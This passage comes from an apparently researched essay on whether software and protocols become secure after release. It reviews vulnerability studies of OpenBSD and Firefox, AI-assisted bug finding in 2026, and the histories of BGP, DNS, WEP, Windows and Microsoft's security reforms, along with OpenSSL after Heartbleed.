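Version 2.3 also wasn't OpenBSD's first release. The project began in 1996 with version 2.0, which was based on an existing system, NetBSD. Before version 2.2, the developers audited the code and fixed many vulnerabilities without reporting them. Ozment and Schechter started at 2.3 because it was the first stable release with consistent records. Their data therefore leave out the flaws most likely to reveal haste in a first version, and can't show whether first versions have more vulnerabilities per line of code.

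The study is better evidence on how long early flaws last. Half of the reported foundational vulnerabilities went undiscovered for at least 2.6 years. Reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and the only one that fitted acceptably implied that people had found 68 percent of the foundational vulnerabilities and that about 42 remained. Early code can therefore be the main influence on a system's security for years, even if it is no worse than later code, because developers keep so much of it.

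### Safer programs, but not always safer new code

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and traced another 1,630 in nine years of the Firefox browser. In both programs, the number of known flaws per line fell from release to release, with few exceptions. But the number per line of newly added code fluctuated without a lasting decline. The programs seem to have become safer mainly because developers repaired old code, not because they wrote better new code.

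Part of the decline comes from the method. Shi and colleagues could count a flaw only if someone had found it by 2020. Half of the Firefox flaws took more than 308 days to fix after the release that introduced them, and a quarter took more than two years. The newest releases therefore look cleaner than they were, as the researchers acknowledge. The problem matters less for OpenBSD's early releases, which people had two decades to examine.

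It is also difficult to tell when a flaw was introduced. Shi and colleagues checked when developers had last edited the lines that a repair changed. In one OpenBSD repair, developers deleted a faulty 64-line function. They had last edited 63 of those lines for version 6.2 and the other for version 4.5, released about eight years earlier, so the flaw could date from either version. The earliest and latest possible dates agreed for only 38 percent of OpenBSD flaws and 44 percent of Firefox flaws.

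The Firefox data have the same gap at the beginning as the OpenBSD data. Shi and colleagues started with version 4.0, released in 2011, although Firefox 1.0 came out in 2004. They treated any older flaw as if it had first appeared in 4.0.

Programmers on both projects kept making the same kinds of mistakes, especially in handling memory. Both programs are written mostly in C and C++, in which programmers must manage memory themselves, so moving to a memory-safe language might improve new code more than experience does.

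### Does finding flaws use them up?

Developers can make up for a weak first version only if their fixes noticeably reduce the number of flaws left to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that they do. He examined how quickly people found vulnerabilities in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. The rate trended downward in three of the four, but not clearly enough in any of them to rule out a constant rate.

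He then grouped vulnerabilities from many programs by the year in which they first appeared. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. People found half of the vulnerabilities in about two and a half years, on the reading of the data most favourable to repair. Severe flaws seemed to run out slightly more slowly than the rest.

Rescorla's result does not rule out a moderate decline, since small numbers of flaws make any trend hard to detect. His database also tended to list only the most recent versions affected by each flaw, whereas Ozment and Schechter checked the code itself. They chose OpenBSD partly because its developers worked so hard on security. If reports had not declined there, they would have had little reason to expect a decline elsewhere. Their finding shows that sustained repair can work, but other developers may not make the same effort.

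Neither study measured how hard people were searching, although in August and Niculescu's model the number of reports depends on that as well as on the number of flaws left. If a program has 100 flaws and people have a 2 percent chance of finding each one in a given month, they will report about two a month. If developers then repair half of the flaws while the search effort doubles, people will still report about two a month. If people lose interest in searching instead, reports will fall even if developers have repaired nothing.

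### The honeymoon effect

Clark and colleagues (2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62 percent of them, the wait between the release and its first publicly known vulnerability was longer than the wait between the first vulnerability and the second. One might expect the reverse, since a new release still has all of its flaws and the first should be found quickly. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases. The first wait, which they called a honeymoon, had a median length of 110 days.

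If people found flaws at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw would be longer than the wait for the second in 50 percent of cases, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second would be 1. If the rate rose by half after the first discovery, the first wait would be longer in 60 percent of cases, and the median ratio would be 1.5. The actual figures are close to those in the second scenario.

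Outsiders get to know a release better after it goes on sale, but its code doesn't get worse, so code quality can't explain the rise. Attackers need time to learn how a program works, and finding one flaw may give them tools that help them find the next. News of the first flaw may also attract other attackers. Clark and colleagues could not separate these explanations, but they had other evidence that familiarity matters. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to that release as when it came from an earlier version, whose code attackers had already had time to study.

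Of the first vulnerabilities found in each release, 77 percent also affected at least one earlier version, so they weren't easy flaws that a few more days of testing would have caught.

A few months without a reported vulnerability after launch are therefore poor evidence that a team took care. A careless team with an unfamiliar program may have a longer honeymoon than a careful team that reuses well-known code. If Clark and colleagues are right, a true first version should have an especially long honeymoon, because attackers have no earlier version to study. Its developers could easily mistake this honeymoon for evidence that they skipped nothing important.

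The honeymoon effect has a large exception, because about a fifth of the first vulnerabilities were already public when the product was released. Including them cuts the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1, which means no honeymoon. The 700 releases are also not independent, since one old flaw can be the first vulnerability in several versions of the same program.

### Firefox's six-week releases

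In 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version of Firefox every six weeks instead of about once a year. It later added a slower edition for large organisations, with yearly updates and almost nothing but security fixes in between. Clark, Collis and colleagues (2014), in *Moving Targets*, compared the two editions over the same period. Each rapid release added an average of 290,000 lines of code, and each update to the slow edition added about 4,700. Yet people found 465 vulnerabilities in the rapid edition and 420 in the slow one, and all 420 affected both.

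New code seems to have added little to the danger users faced while each version was current. But six weeks is too short to judge the code's quality. In the data from Shi and colleagues, people took roughly 308 days to find half of Firefox's flaws. If they found flaws at a steady rate, they would find only 9 percent in the first six weeks, so the new code could have had twice as many flaws without much effect on the totals. The slow edition also took in the rapid edition's new features once a year, so its code was not all written at the old pace.

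Across all versions of Firefox, the average number of vulnerabilities disclosed every six weeks rose from 22 in the two years before the new release schedule to 30 in the two years after it. Most of them were in older code, and Firefox grew by more than 40 percent between versions 5 and 20, so the rise doesn't show that the new schedule made the code less secure.

Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014) studied reliability in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality*. They found no significant change in the number of crash-related bugs users reported per day after Firefox switched to rapid releases. Developers fixed bugs faster but fixed a smaller share of them. When Firefox crashed, it had typically been running for 360 seconds, compared with 660 before the switch. A Mozilla engineer told them that other large projects had started at about the same time and might explain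 some of the difference. Crashes don't seem to have become more frequent. A developer's blog post, *Rapid releases and crashes*, reports 1.8 crashes per 100 daily users for a late version of the old series, and 1.4 and 1.6 for the first two versions on the new schedule.

These studies are weak tests of deadline pressure, because a feature that misses one release can go into the next one six weeks later. *Rapid releases and security*, a post on the same blog, reports that developers felt less pressure to rush half-finished features in before the cut-off. Security reviews could also happen earlier, and reviewers no longer had twenty to do in one month. Each version still spent at least 18 weeks in development and testing, because Mozilla worked on several versions at once.

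*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, gives some evidence of more pressure at the testing stage. In the 312,502 test runs they analysed, testing moved closer to the release date, though a Mozilla test engineer did not confirm this. The median number of daily testers fell from 1.7 to 1, while the number of test runs rose from 51 to 127. With fewer people running more tests on a narrower set of features, Mozilla kept to the schedule without an obvious loss of security. A company that shortened its release cycle without reorganising its testing might do worse.

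### What AI tools found in 2026

By 2026, AI had made the search for flaws so much faster that older counts look very incomplete. According to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*, Mozilla fixed 423 security problems in Firefox in April 2026, up from its previous record of 76 in March. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that 271 of the fixes in Firefox 150 came from one evaluation by Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

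Even for a single release, the number of recorded flaws depends on the source. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla's official notice for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries, because some entries combine many separate flaws. A researcher who counted the entries in the notice would record less than a sixth as many flaws as one who used the announced figure of 271.

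Some of the Firefox flaws were up to 20 years old. A 20-year-old flaw was present in every release that Shi and colleagues studied, but they couldn't count it because nobody had found it. eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* reports that the model also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. That bug dates from about 1999, within roughly a year of the first version Ozment and Schechter studied, and it went unnoticed through decades of work by unusually careful developers.

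These old flaws show that repair after release can be very slow, but they don't show that early code is worse. Journalists naturally pick out the oldest bugs. A fair comparison would need the age of all 271 Firefox flaws and the amount of code that survives from each year.

Mozilla now argues that a program's defects "are finite" and that defenders can find them all. If so, Rescorla's doubts may apply only to a time when finding flaws required scarce human experts. Mozilla also plans to have AI check every change to Firefox's code as developers make it. New code would then get a thorough search before release, whereas people found most of the older flaws in the records only after years of use.

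## Histories of systems secured or made safe after release

Vulnerability records mostly list coding mistakes. The first versions of some systems instead lacked a protection in their design, so even a program that implemented the design perfectly was unsafe. Histories of these systems show how long a remedy took, and sometimes include the designers' own reasons for leaving the protection out.

### What the internet's designers put first

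In *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, David Clark (1988) ranked the goals of the internet's early architects by importance. Keeping communication going when parts of the network failed came first, cost came fifth, and tracking who used which resources came last. Clark attributed this order to the military setting, because in wartime people care more about getting resources into use than about accounting for them.

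The list omits security, which Clark called "somewhat odd" in a 2013 commentary on his own paper. He found it difficult to reconstruct what the designers had been thinking. When he listed requirements for a new internet around 2008, he put security first. He has also given a reason unrelated to time pressure. He told SC Magazine that the founders decided they had no control over what application designers would do, and so underrated how much those designers mattered to security.

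Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, has said that he left encryption out of them partly because he was in a hurry. In an interview quoted in KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, he said that after five years of work he wanted to find out whether the system worked. Stopping to add public-key encryption would not have helped his "sense of urgency", so he and his colleagues left it out, and he thought security could come later. The urgency seems to have been his own rather than the result of a set deadline. More time might not have been enough, since KnowBe4 also reports that the US National Security Agency resisted encryption of the protocols in 1978.

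### Internet routing

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which internet addresses they can deliver traffic to. The first version, published in June 1989, gave networks no way to check whether another network was entitled to the addresses it announced. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to YouTube's addresses. Its upstream provider passed the announcement on, and for about two hours YouTube traffic from around the world went to Pakistan, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026).

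BGP's designers worked fast. Almes (2013) recalls in *The story of BGP* that the protocol BGP replaced sent a complete list of routes with each update and could not keep up as the number of networks grew. During a break at a meeting in January 1989, engineers sketched a replacement on three napkins. One of them writes in the foreword to O'Reilly's *Practical BGP* that they had two working programs in less than a month.

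A slower team might still have left security out of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). According to *The Border Gateway Protocol 25 Years On*, the original design view was that routing information is public, so securing the connection between two networks would gain little. Huston (2019) writes in *30 Years of BGP* that the designers expected mutual trust. Murphy (2006), in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*, also attributes the lack of protection to the protocol's origins before the internet became "perilous".

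The later versions of BGP are only a partial test of whether the rushed first month explains the missing security, because engineers were still under pressure when they wrote them. They published BGP-3 in 1991 and BGP-4 in 1994, and neither version let networks check who was entitled to an address. That five more years didn't fix this suggests the rushed start wasn't the whole problem. But during those years the internet was running out of one class of addresses, and its list of routes was growing exponentially.

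The main remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which networks may announce the block, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. Work on RPKI began in 2006, and the regional organisations that hand out addresses began issuing certificates in 2011, 22 years after the first version of BGP.

Signed records first covered a majority of routes for IPv4, the older and more common kind of address, in 2024, according to *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024). IPinfo found that the share of all routed address blocks with a valid record rose from 54.0 percent in September 2025 to 70.3 percent a year later. Much of the rise came from China, where coverage went from 4 percent to 81 percent within a few months of 2026, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The work there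 had gone undone for years until the national registry and the big carriers decided to do it.

Fewer networks check the records. Hermoso (2026), in *Routing security in APAC*, reports that 26.6 percent of measurement points were behind a network that checks. She explains that operators sign first because signing carries little risk, and delay checking because they fear blocking legitimate traffic. Even so, IPinfo found that a typical route that failed the check reached only two of the routers that feed public monitoring projects, while a valid one reached 596. Large carriers probably account for the difference, because a carrier that drops a false route also protects the networks that depend on it.

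RPKI checks only which network a route starts from, so an attacker can still invent a path that ends at the rightful owner. A newer kind of record helps networks detect false paths. About 0.5 percent of networks had published one by early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). (APNIC is the address registry for Asia and the Pacific.)

### Internet names

The Domain Name System (DNS), introduced in 1983, translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. In the original design, a computer that asked for an address could not verify who had answered. It accepted any reply that appeared to come from the right server and carried the same 16-bit number as the request. An attacker who guessed the number and replied first could send people to a false site.

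Growth was also the pressing problem for DNS, which replaced a single file of names that one institute maintained by hand and every other site copied. But the users were mostly researchers who knew and trusted one another, and there is little sign that the designers had planned a protection and ran out of time to add it.

The remedy, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures to the answers. Engineers published a first standard in 1997 and a more workable one in 2005, and the top level of the naming system has had signatures since 2010. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a fast way to plant false answers. *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web* describes the flaw as a remnant of the original trusting program. Software makers released a patch that made attackers guess a second number, which raised the possibilities from 65,536 to as many as four billion. Each operator could install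 the patch without waiting for anyone else, and its success probably made DNSSEC seem less urgent.

By 2025, 36 percent of users' queries went through a server that checks DNSSEC signatures, but only 7 percent of domains had signed their own records, according to figures quoted by CircleID. If signing and checking are unrelated, DNSSEC protects about 2.5 percent of lookups of a domain picked at random. CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC, but Fewer Than One in Ten Use It* reports a study of 698 companies that sell domain names, which found DNSSEC enabled on 9.46 percent of their own domains. APNIC (2025) noted that some internet providers were switching the checks off, and that some found the case for them unclear.

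Money partly explains figures like these, which a shortage of time can't explain after two decades. APNIC reported in 2023 that 4.3 percent of .com domains had DNSSEC signatures, compared with about 60 percent of Dutch .nl domains, where there were financial incentives to sign. Rules also matter, because automation would make signing easier, but .com and similar domains can't use it without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. According to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), small differences between existing systems were holding this up, and .com alone has 42 percent of the world's domains.

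### Wi-Fi encryption

Unlike BGP and DNS, the first Wi-Fi standard, published in 1997, included a protection, called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). WEP scrambled each packet of data with a key made from a shared secret and one of 16.8 million possible 24-bit numbers. A busy access point sending 1,500-byte packets at 11 megabits a second would use all the numbers in about five hours, and devices that chose them at random would probably repeat one within 5,000 packets. Anyone who recorded two packets scrambled with the same key could learn a good deal about their contents. In 2001, Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir described a way to work out the shared secret from enough recorded traffic.

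Export controls explain part of WEP's weakness. US rules at the time made it hard to sell products abroad with secret keys longer than 40 bits, and wireless cards had slow processors, which favoured a light cipher. But WEP's 24-bit initialization vector was not secret, so export rules gave the designers no reason to keep it short. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, who published several attacks on WEP in 2001, thought public review by cryptographers would have improved the design. The standards group had been working since 1990, so ignorance of the danger explains the flaw better than haste does.

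The repair shows clearer signs of hurry. The industry needed a fix that would run on the cards people already owned, so in 2003, before the full standard was ready, it released an interim scheme called WPA. WPA kept WEP's cipher but changed the key for every packet. The old processors could run only a weak test for forged packets, so a device that detected two forgeries within a minute shut down its connections for a minute. The full replacement, WPA2, followed in 2004 and usually needed new hardware.

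WPA2 spread much faster than DNSSEC. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which owns the Wi-Fi trademark, has required it on newly certified devices since 2006 and its successor, WPA3, since 2020. A household also gets the full benefit as soon as its own router and laptops support the new scheme, even if its neighbours don't upgrade. But certification did not fix equipment already in use. In 2005, thieves broke into the retailer TJX through a store network that still used WEP and later stole data on at least 45 million payment cards.

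### Windows 95 and 98

Windows 95 and 98 had almost no protection between users, or between a program and the rest of the computer. The file system did not record who was allowed to open a file, and on a typical home computer anyone could get past the password prompt by pressing Cancel.

Microsoft had already released a more secure system, Windows NT, in 1993, with user accounts and file permissions. But NT needed about 12 megabytes of memory when many home computers had four, and it ran older programs and games less reliably. Few home buyers in 1995 were asking for file permissions, and many expected their old software to work. These reasons add to Anderson's point about the need to attract application developers.

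The lack of access controls in Windows 95 looks more like a choice about customers and hardware than a result of deadline pressure. Microsoft evidently could delay the product, which slipped from 1994 and went on sale in August 1995, but it didn't use the delay to add access controls. Deadline pressure may well have affected the number of bugs.

Microsoft's remedy was to replace the whole system. Windows XP brought the NT design to home users in 2001, and every version of Windows that Microsoft supports in 2026 descends from NT. But many older programs relied on being able to change anything on the computer, so XP normally gave home users administrator powers, which any malicious program they ran also had. Microsoft didn't restrict those powers by default until Windows Vista, which reached consumers in 2007, five years after the company had begun wider security reforms.

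### Why late protection costs more

Flaws in a protocol are much harder to fix than bugs in one program, as the security researcher Steven Bellovin wrote when he looked back at his 1989 paper on the internet's weaknesses. One reason is that a changed protocol has to keep working with equipment that follows the old rules. In *Happy Birthday BGP* (ISP Column, 2019), Geoff Huston describes how BGP grew from about 500 networks to 70,000 and argues that small changes succeeded because networks could adopt them piecemeal. Longer network numbers, for example, came into use without everyone having to switch on the same day. Huston doubts that anyone could replace BGP outright unless something broke first.

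Many protections are also worth little to the first people who adopt them. Suppose that checking routes would save a network *b* dollars a year if every other network signed its addresses, and costs *c* dollars a year. If a share *q* of networks has signed and the saving rises in proportion, checking pays when

*bq* > *c*

A network that could save $200,000 by checking, at a cost of $50,000, gains only after a quarter of the others have signed. Signing brings little benefit until others check. Subsidies for Dutch domains and the decision by China's registry and carriers avoided this problem because they didn't depend on each owner finding it worthwhile to act early.

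A third problem is that a new check blocks things people built on the assumption that everything is trusted, such as Windows programs written to run with full control. Kentik reports that a mistake in North Korea's first RPKI records cut off the country's small internet.

This history doesn't prove that the designers should have waited. The regional address registries that now issue RPKI certificates didn't exist in 1989, so a secure BGP would have needed new institutions as well as new code. The first version was useful for years before attacks became a serious problem, and networks might have chosen a simpler protocol over a slower, more demanding one.

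### Two accident inquiries

Designers' recollections decades later are weak evidence about deadline pressure. Accident investigators can gather stronger evidence because they see internal documents and question the people involved. Two official inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX examined schedule pressure in detail. Neither craft was strictly a first version, since Challenger broke apart on the shuttle programme's 25th mission and the MAX was the fourth generation of an airliner that had entered service in 1968.

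On 28 January 1986, a rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed in the cold, destroying the shuttle and killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, appointed by President Reagan, found that NASA was straining its staff and its stock of spare parts to increase flights toward a goal of 24 a year by 1990. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). A NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, which the Commission concluded they did to accommodate NASA, a major customer.

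The testimony therefore shows pressure about a launch date and a reversal that followed it, but not that NASA would have grounded the shuttle under a looser schedule. Engineers had found O-ring damage after earlier flights, and NASA had kept flying. The textbook chapter *Secure Systems Development* emphasises poor communication, since one organisation knew about the damage and another about the effect of cold, and the concerns never reached NASA's top management. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people at NASA had gradually come to regard the damage as normal. The press reported rumours of pressure from outside NASA, but everyone with a key role in the decision denied it under oath.

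The 737 MAX crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that Boeing had been under intense pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo and keep the 737 MAX on schedule, and that managers had put up a countdown clock. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million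 discount per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

These documents are better evidence of commercial pressure than of a shortage of time. Simulator training would have cost Boeing the same discount whether the aircraft was early or late, and Boeing delivered the first MAX in May 2017, some months earlier than originally announced. The committee did not produce a document showing that a manager kept MCAS to one sensor to save time, so that claim is an inference.

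The response to the first 737 MAX crash is a purer case of fixing a system after release. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on a software change, and the second crash came less than five months after the first, before the change was ready. US regulators then grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on certification.

### Systems built with strong safety from the start

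The shuttle also carried some of the most reliable software of its time. In *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996), the journalist Charles Fishman reported that the last three versions of its flight software, each 420,000 lines long, had one known error apiece. Maintaining it took 260 people and about $35 million a year, or $83 per line. Programmers planned each change in writing before they edited the code, and when they found an error, they also looked for the fault in their methods that had let it through.

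Those figures describe versions written after about 15 years of flights. The first version was good, but a timing fault between the main and backup computers stopped the first launch attempt in April 1981. The shuttle flew two days later. So even in this case, part of the software's quality came from improvements after release, which worked because NASA kept paying for them.

The seL4 kernel is a clearer example of building in safety from the start. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can reach. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including new tools and methods. The researchers estimated that a similar proof would take about six, so building and proving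 another such kernel would take nearly four times as much work as building it alone, instead of ten times. Verifying the C code exposed 144 bugs that earlier testing and use had missed.

The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, and it can't make up for something missing from the specification. If BGP's designers had proved their programs correct in 1989, the programs would still have accepted Pakistan Telecom's route, because the specification required it.

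Both projects were also unusually free from commercial pressure. The shuttle programmers had one customer, whose astronauts could die if the software failed, and the seL4 team worked at a research institute with no competitor about to take its market. Both programs were small compared with Windows. They show that strong safety was possible at a known price, but not that a company racing its competitors would have paid it.

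### What chosen cases can prove

People remember most of these systems for their failures, but remember the shuttle software and seL4 for having so few. Cases chosen this way can disprove a sweeping claim. Windows 95 came out late and still lacked file permissions, so extra time doesn't guarantee protection. Cerf's account shows that urgency can lead designers to leave out a protection they knew about.

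Like surveys of failed projects, histories of systems secured after release can't show how often deadline pressure strips out safety work. If 20 of 100 protocols designed in a hurry lacked a vital protection, and so did 20 of 100 designed without time pressure, a historian who studied only the 40 flawed ones could still write 20 accurate accounts in which a rushed design came before a disaster.

A fairer test would take every internet standard from a fixed period, such as 1985 to 1995, and rate how urgently people needed each one. Reviewers who had not seen those ratings would then judge which protections each standard lacked against attacks that experts already understood when it came out.

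## What changed practice inside software organisations

Comparing a company before and after it changes how it works is more useful than studying the history of a single system, because much the same people build much the same product both times. Judging such a reform requires knowing what the company changed, what anyone measured before and after, what else changed at the time, and whether the reform lasted. It also matters whether the reform works by protecting time for safety work, making safe work easier, or giving someone the power to stop a release.

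### Microsoft stops work on Windows

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates emailed all of Microsoft's full-time employees that when they faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security." The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces the memo in full. Gates mentioned the highly publicised computer viruses of the previous year. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to act. *Secure Systems Development* describes companies moving their servers to Linux and some individuals starting to buy Macs.

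Microsoft then sent most of its developers on a month-long course in secure programming. Work on its next server system, Windows Server 2003, almost stopped, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). A conference slide, USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*, cites a New York Times figure of 7,000 programmers, which would make the month equal to nearly 600 years of one person's work. In a "security push", the developers also listed what an attacker might want from the nearly finished system and how an attacker could reach it, and they reviewed and tested the code. Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, told Network World that the company had delayed Windows Server 2003 by nine months because of security issues.

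Microsoft's senior leaders approved a permanent version of this process about two years after the memo, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. Lipner and Howard (2005) describe the process in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. Each product team got a security adviser at the planning stage, analysed likely attacks during design, and scanned its code with automated tools. A central security team carried out a Final Security Review two to six months before the product was complete. Microsoft required the process for software that handled personal information, connected to the internet or served organisations, but exempted some stand-alone products, such as games for very young children.

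The early results looked good. Microsoft counted 40 "critical" or "important" security bulletins for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days on sale and nine for Windows Server 2003 in the same period, a fall of 78 percent. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives totals of 62 and 24, a fall of 61 percent. Lipner and Howard thought it was too early for conclusive claims.

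Slow adoption probably doesn't explain the fall. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that the more secure server systems would take several years to make up even half of those in use, but Windows 2000 also began with few users. Interest in Windows flaws had probably grown by 2003, which would have raised the later count.

The default settings are a more serious complication. Microsoft shipped Windows Server 2003 with many features switched off, so a flaw in one of them endangered fewer customers. In two years, the company issued only one bulletin for the system's web server, and it concerned a component that was off by default. Switching features off takes much less time than reviewing millions of lines of code, so the bulletin counts don't measure how much of the improvement came from the nine-month delay.

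Lipner and Howard also compared bulletins for a database and an email server before and after updates that followed security pushes. That comparison is weaker because reports of flaws are likely to decline somewhat in any program whose developers keep repairing it, as reports of the oldest flaws in OpenBSD did. A fairer test would have included a similar product that had no security push.

Because Microsoft already dominated desktop computing, a nine-month delay also carried less risk of losing the market to a rival than it would have for a newcomer. If customers were leaving because of poor security, the delay may even have protected sales. This fits Anderson's view that companies ship early to win a market and improve security later, but it doesn't show whether a company still fighting for its market would also wait.

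### The lapse that followed

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, calls the break-in preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The Board quoted Gates's memo and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos".

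The hackers had a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a user has logged in. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had planned to retire it in March 2021. But that year, after a large cloud outage, the company stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had not finished an automatic system, so the old key still worked in 2023. A separate error allowed this key, which was meant for consumer accounts, to open business and government email.

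Microsoft stopped replacing keys after an outage, not to meet a deadline, much as some companies put off security updates for fear of breaking something. Its failure to finish the automatic system looks more like ordinary neglect in favour of other projects, and the Board criticised Microsoft for not giving that work priority.

The Board had no yearly measure of Microsoft's security work and was investigating because something had gone wrong, so hindsight may have influenced its criticism. But it also examined other large cloud companies and found that they had controls Microsoft lacked, which makes hindsight a less likely explanation. The development process may still have worked for the software it covered. Lipner and Howard described a way to build and release software, but replacing keys is routine work in a continuously running service, so the process could have stayed in place while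 the main danger moved to work it didn't cover.

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board had finished its work. In May 2024, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of other priorities, much as Gates had done 22 years earlier. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months.

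Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) put the total at 28. If that total hasn't changed, ten objectives were further behind more than two and a half years after the initiative began.

Most of the published figures count protections that Microsoft has put in place. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), sign-in methods that resist fake login pages cover 99.97 percent of the company's combinations of users and devices, and the company has removed 1.4 million unused applications. The second figure gives some idea of how many unused applications had built up. These changes are worthwhile, but the figures don't measure whether break-ins have become rarer. The number of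 signing keys past their planned retirement date would more directly test whether Microsoft had fixed the failure the Board described.

The Board also advised Microsoft's leaders to consider giving security priority over features until security had improved substantially. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* notes that the company did not halt development of its main products this time, as it had in 2002. Adding engineers may achieve as much as a halt, but a team that must still deliver every planned feature on time has the same reason as before to neglect security.

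### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that much of the internet relies on. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. The flaw exposed an estimated 24 to 55 percent of popular websites that used encryption.

OpenSSL's problems came from underinvestment and had little to do with deadlines. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, reports that the project had no release plan, no full-time developers and about $2,000 a year in donations. Nearly 1,500 reported issues were waiting for an answer. Companies worth billions of dollars used the code, but each could leave the cost of maintaining it to others.

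After Heartbleed, a group of technology companies paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. From July 2014, a core member of the project had to approve every change. The developers removed obsolete code, tested the program automatically, and began fuzzing it, which means feeding it large amounts of malformed input to see whether it fails. The number of unit tests rose from 42 at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in the version released in 2018.

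By the end of 2016, the number of commits, or recorded code changes, had tripled. Over the whole period Walden studied, the average rose from about 60 a month before Heartbleed to 195 afterwards. The number of contributors rose from 51 to 554, although 60 percent of the later contributors made only one change. Commits are a rough measure of safety work because they also include new features and tidying.

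The number of reported flaws rose too:

| Period | Vulnerabilities reported per year | Average severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before Heartbleed | 7.0 | 5.45 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

Of the 91 vulnerabilities that people found in OpenSSL from 2014 to 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were already there in the years when the project looked safer. The fourfold rise in these counts, which came just as companies began paying for OpenSSL's upkeep, therefore doesn't show that the software became more dangerous. Finding the older flaws took work, and once the developers had fixed them, attackers could no longer use them against anyone who installed the update.

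The figure of five makes the new code look somewhat better than it was, because there was much less new code than old and people had had less time to examine it. The later years are better evidence of improvement. Reports fell back to about their earlier rate even though the project now had more developers and regular fuzzing, which suggests that fewer easily found flaws remained. The reported flaws were also less severe on average.

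Walden can't separate the effect of money from the effect of attention. Heartbleed made OpenSSL famous, which attracted volunteers and security researchers, and Google and the OpenBSD project each started a rival version of the code. Some funding was probably necessary, because volunteers had ignored the backlog for years.

Most of the changes lasted until at least 2019, when the study ended. The code kept getting simpler, though it began to grow again in 2016 as developers added features. An outside audit of the 2018 version found two flaws early enough for the developers to fix them before release. Walden suggests judging a project by its activity and working practices instead of its number of known flaws, but warns that one project is too little evidence for a general rule.

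### A language that does the checking

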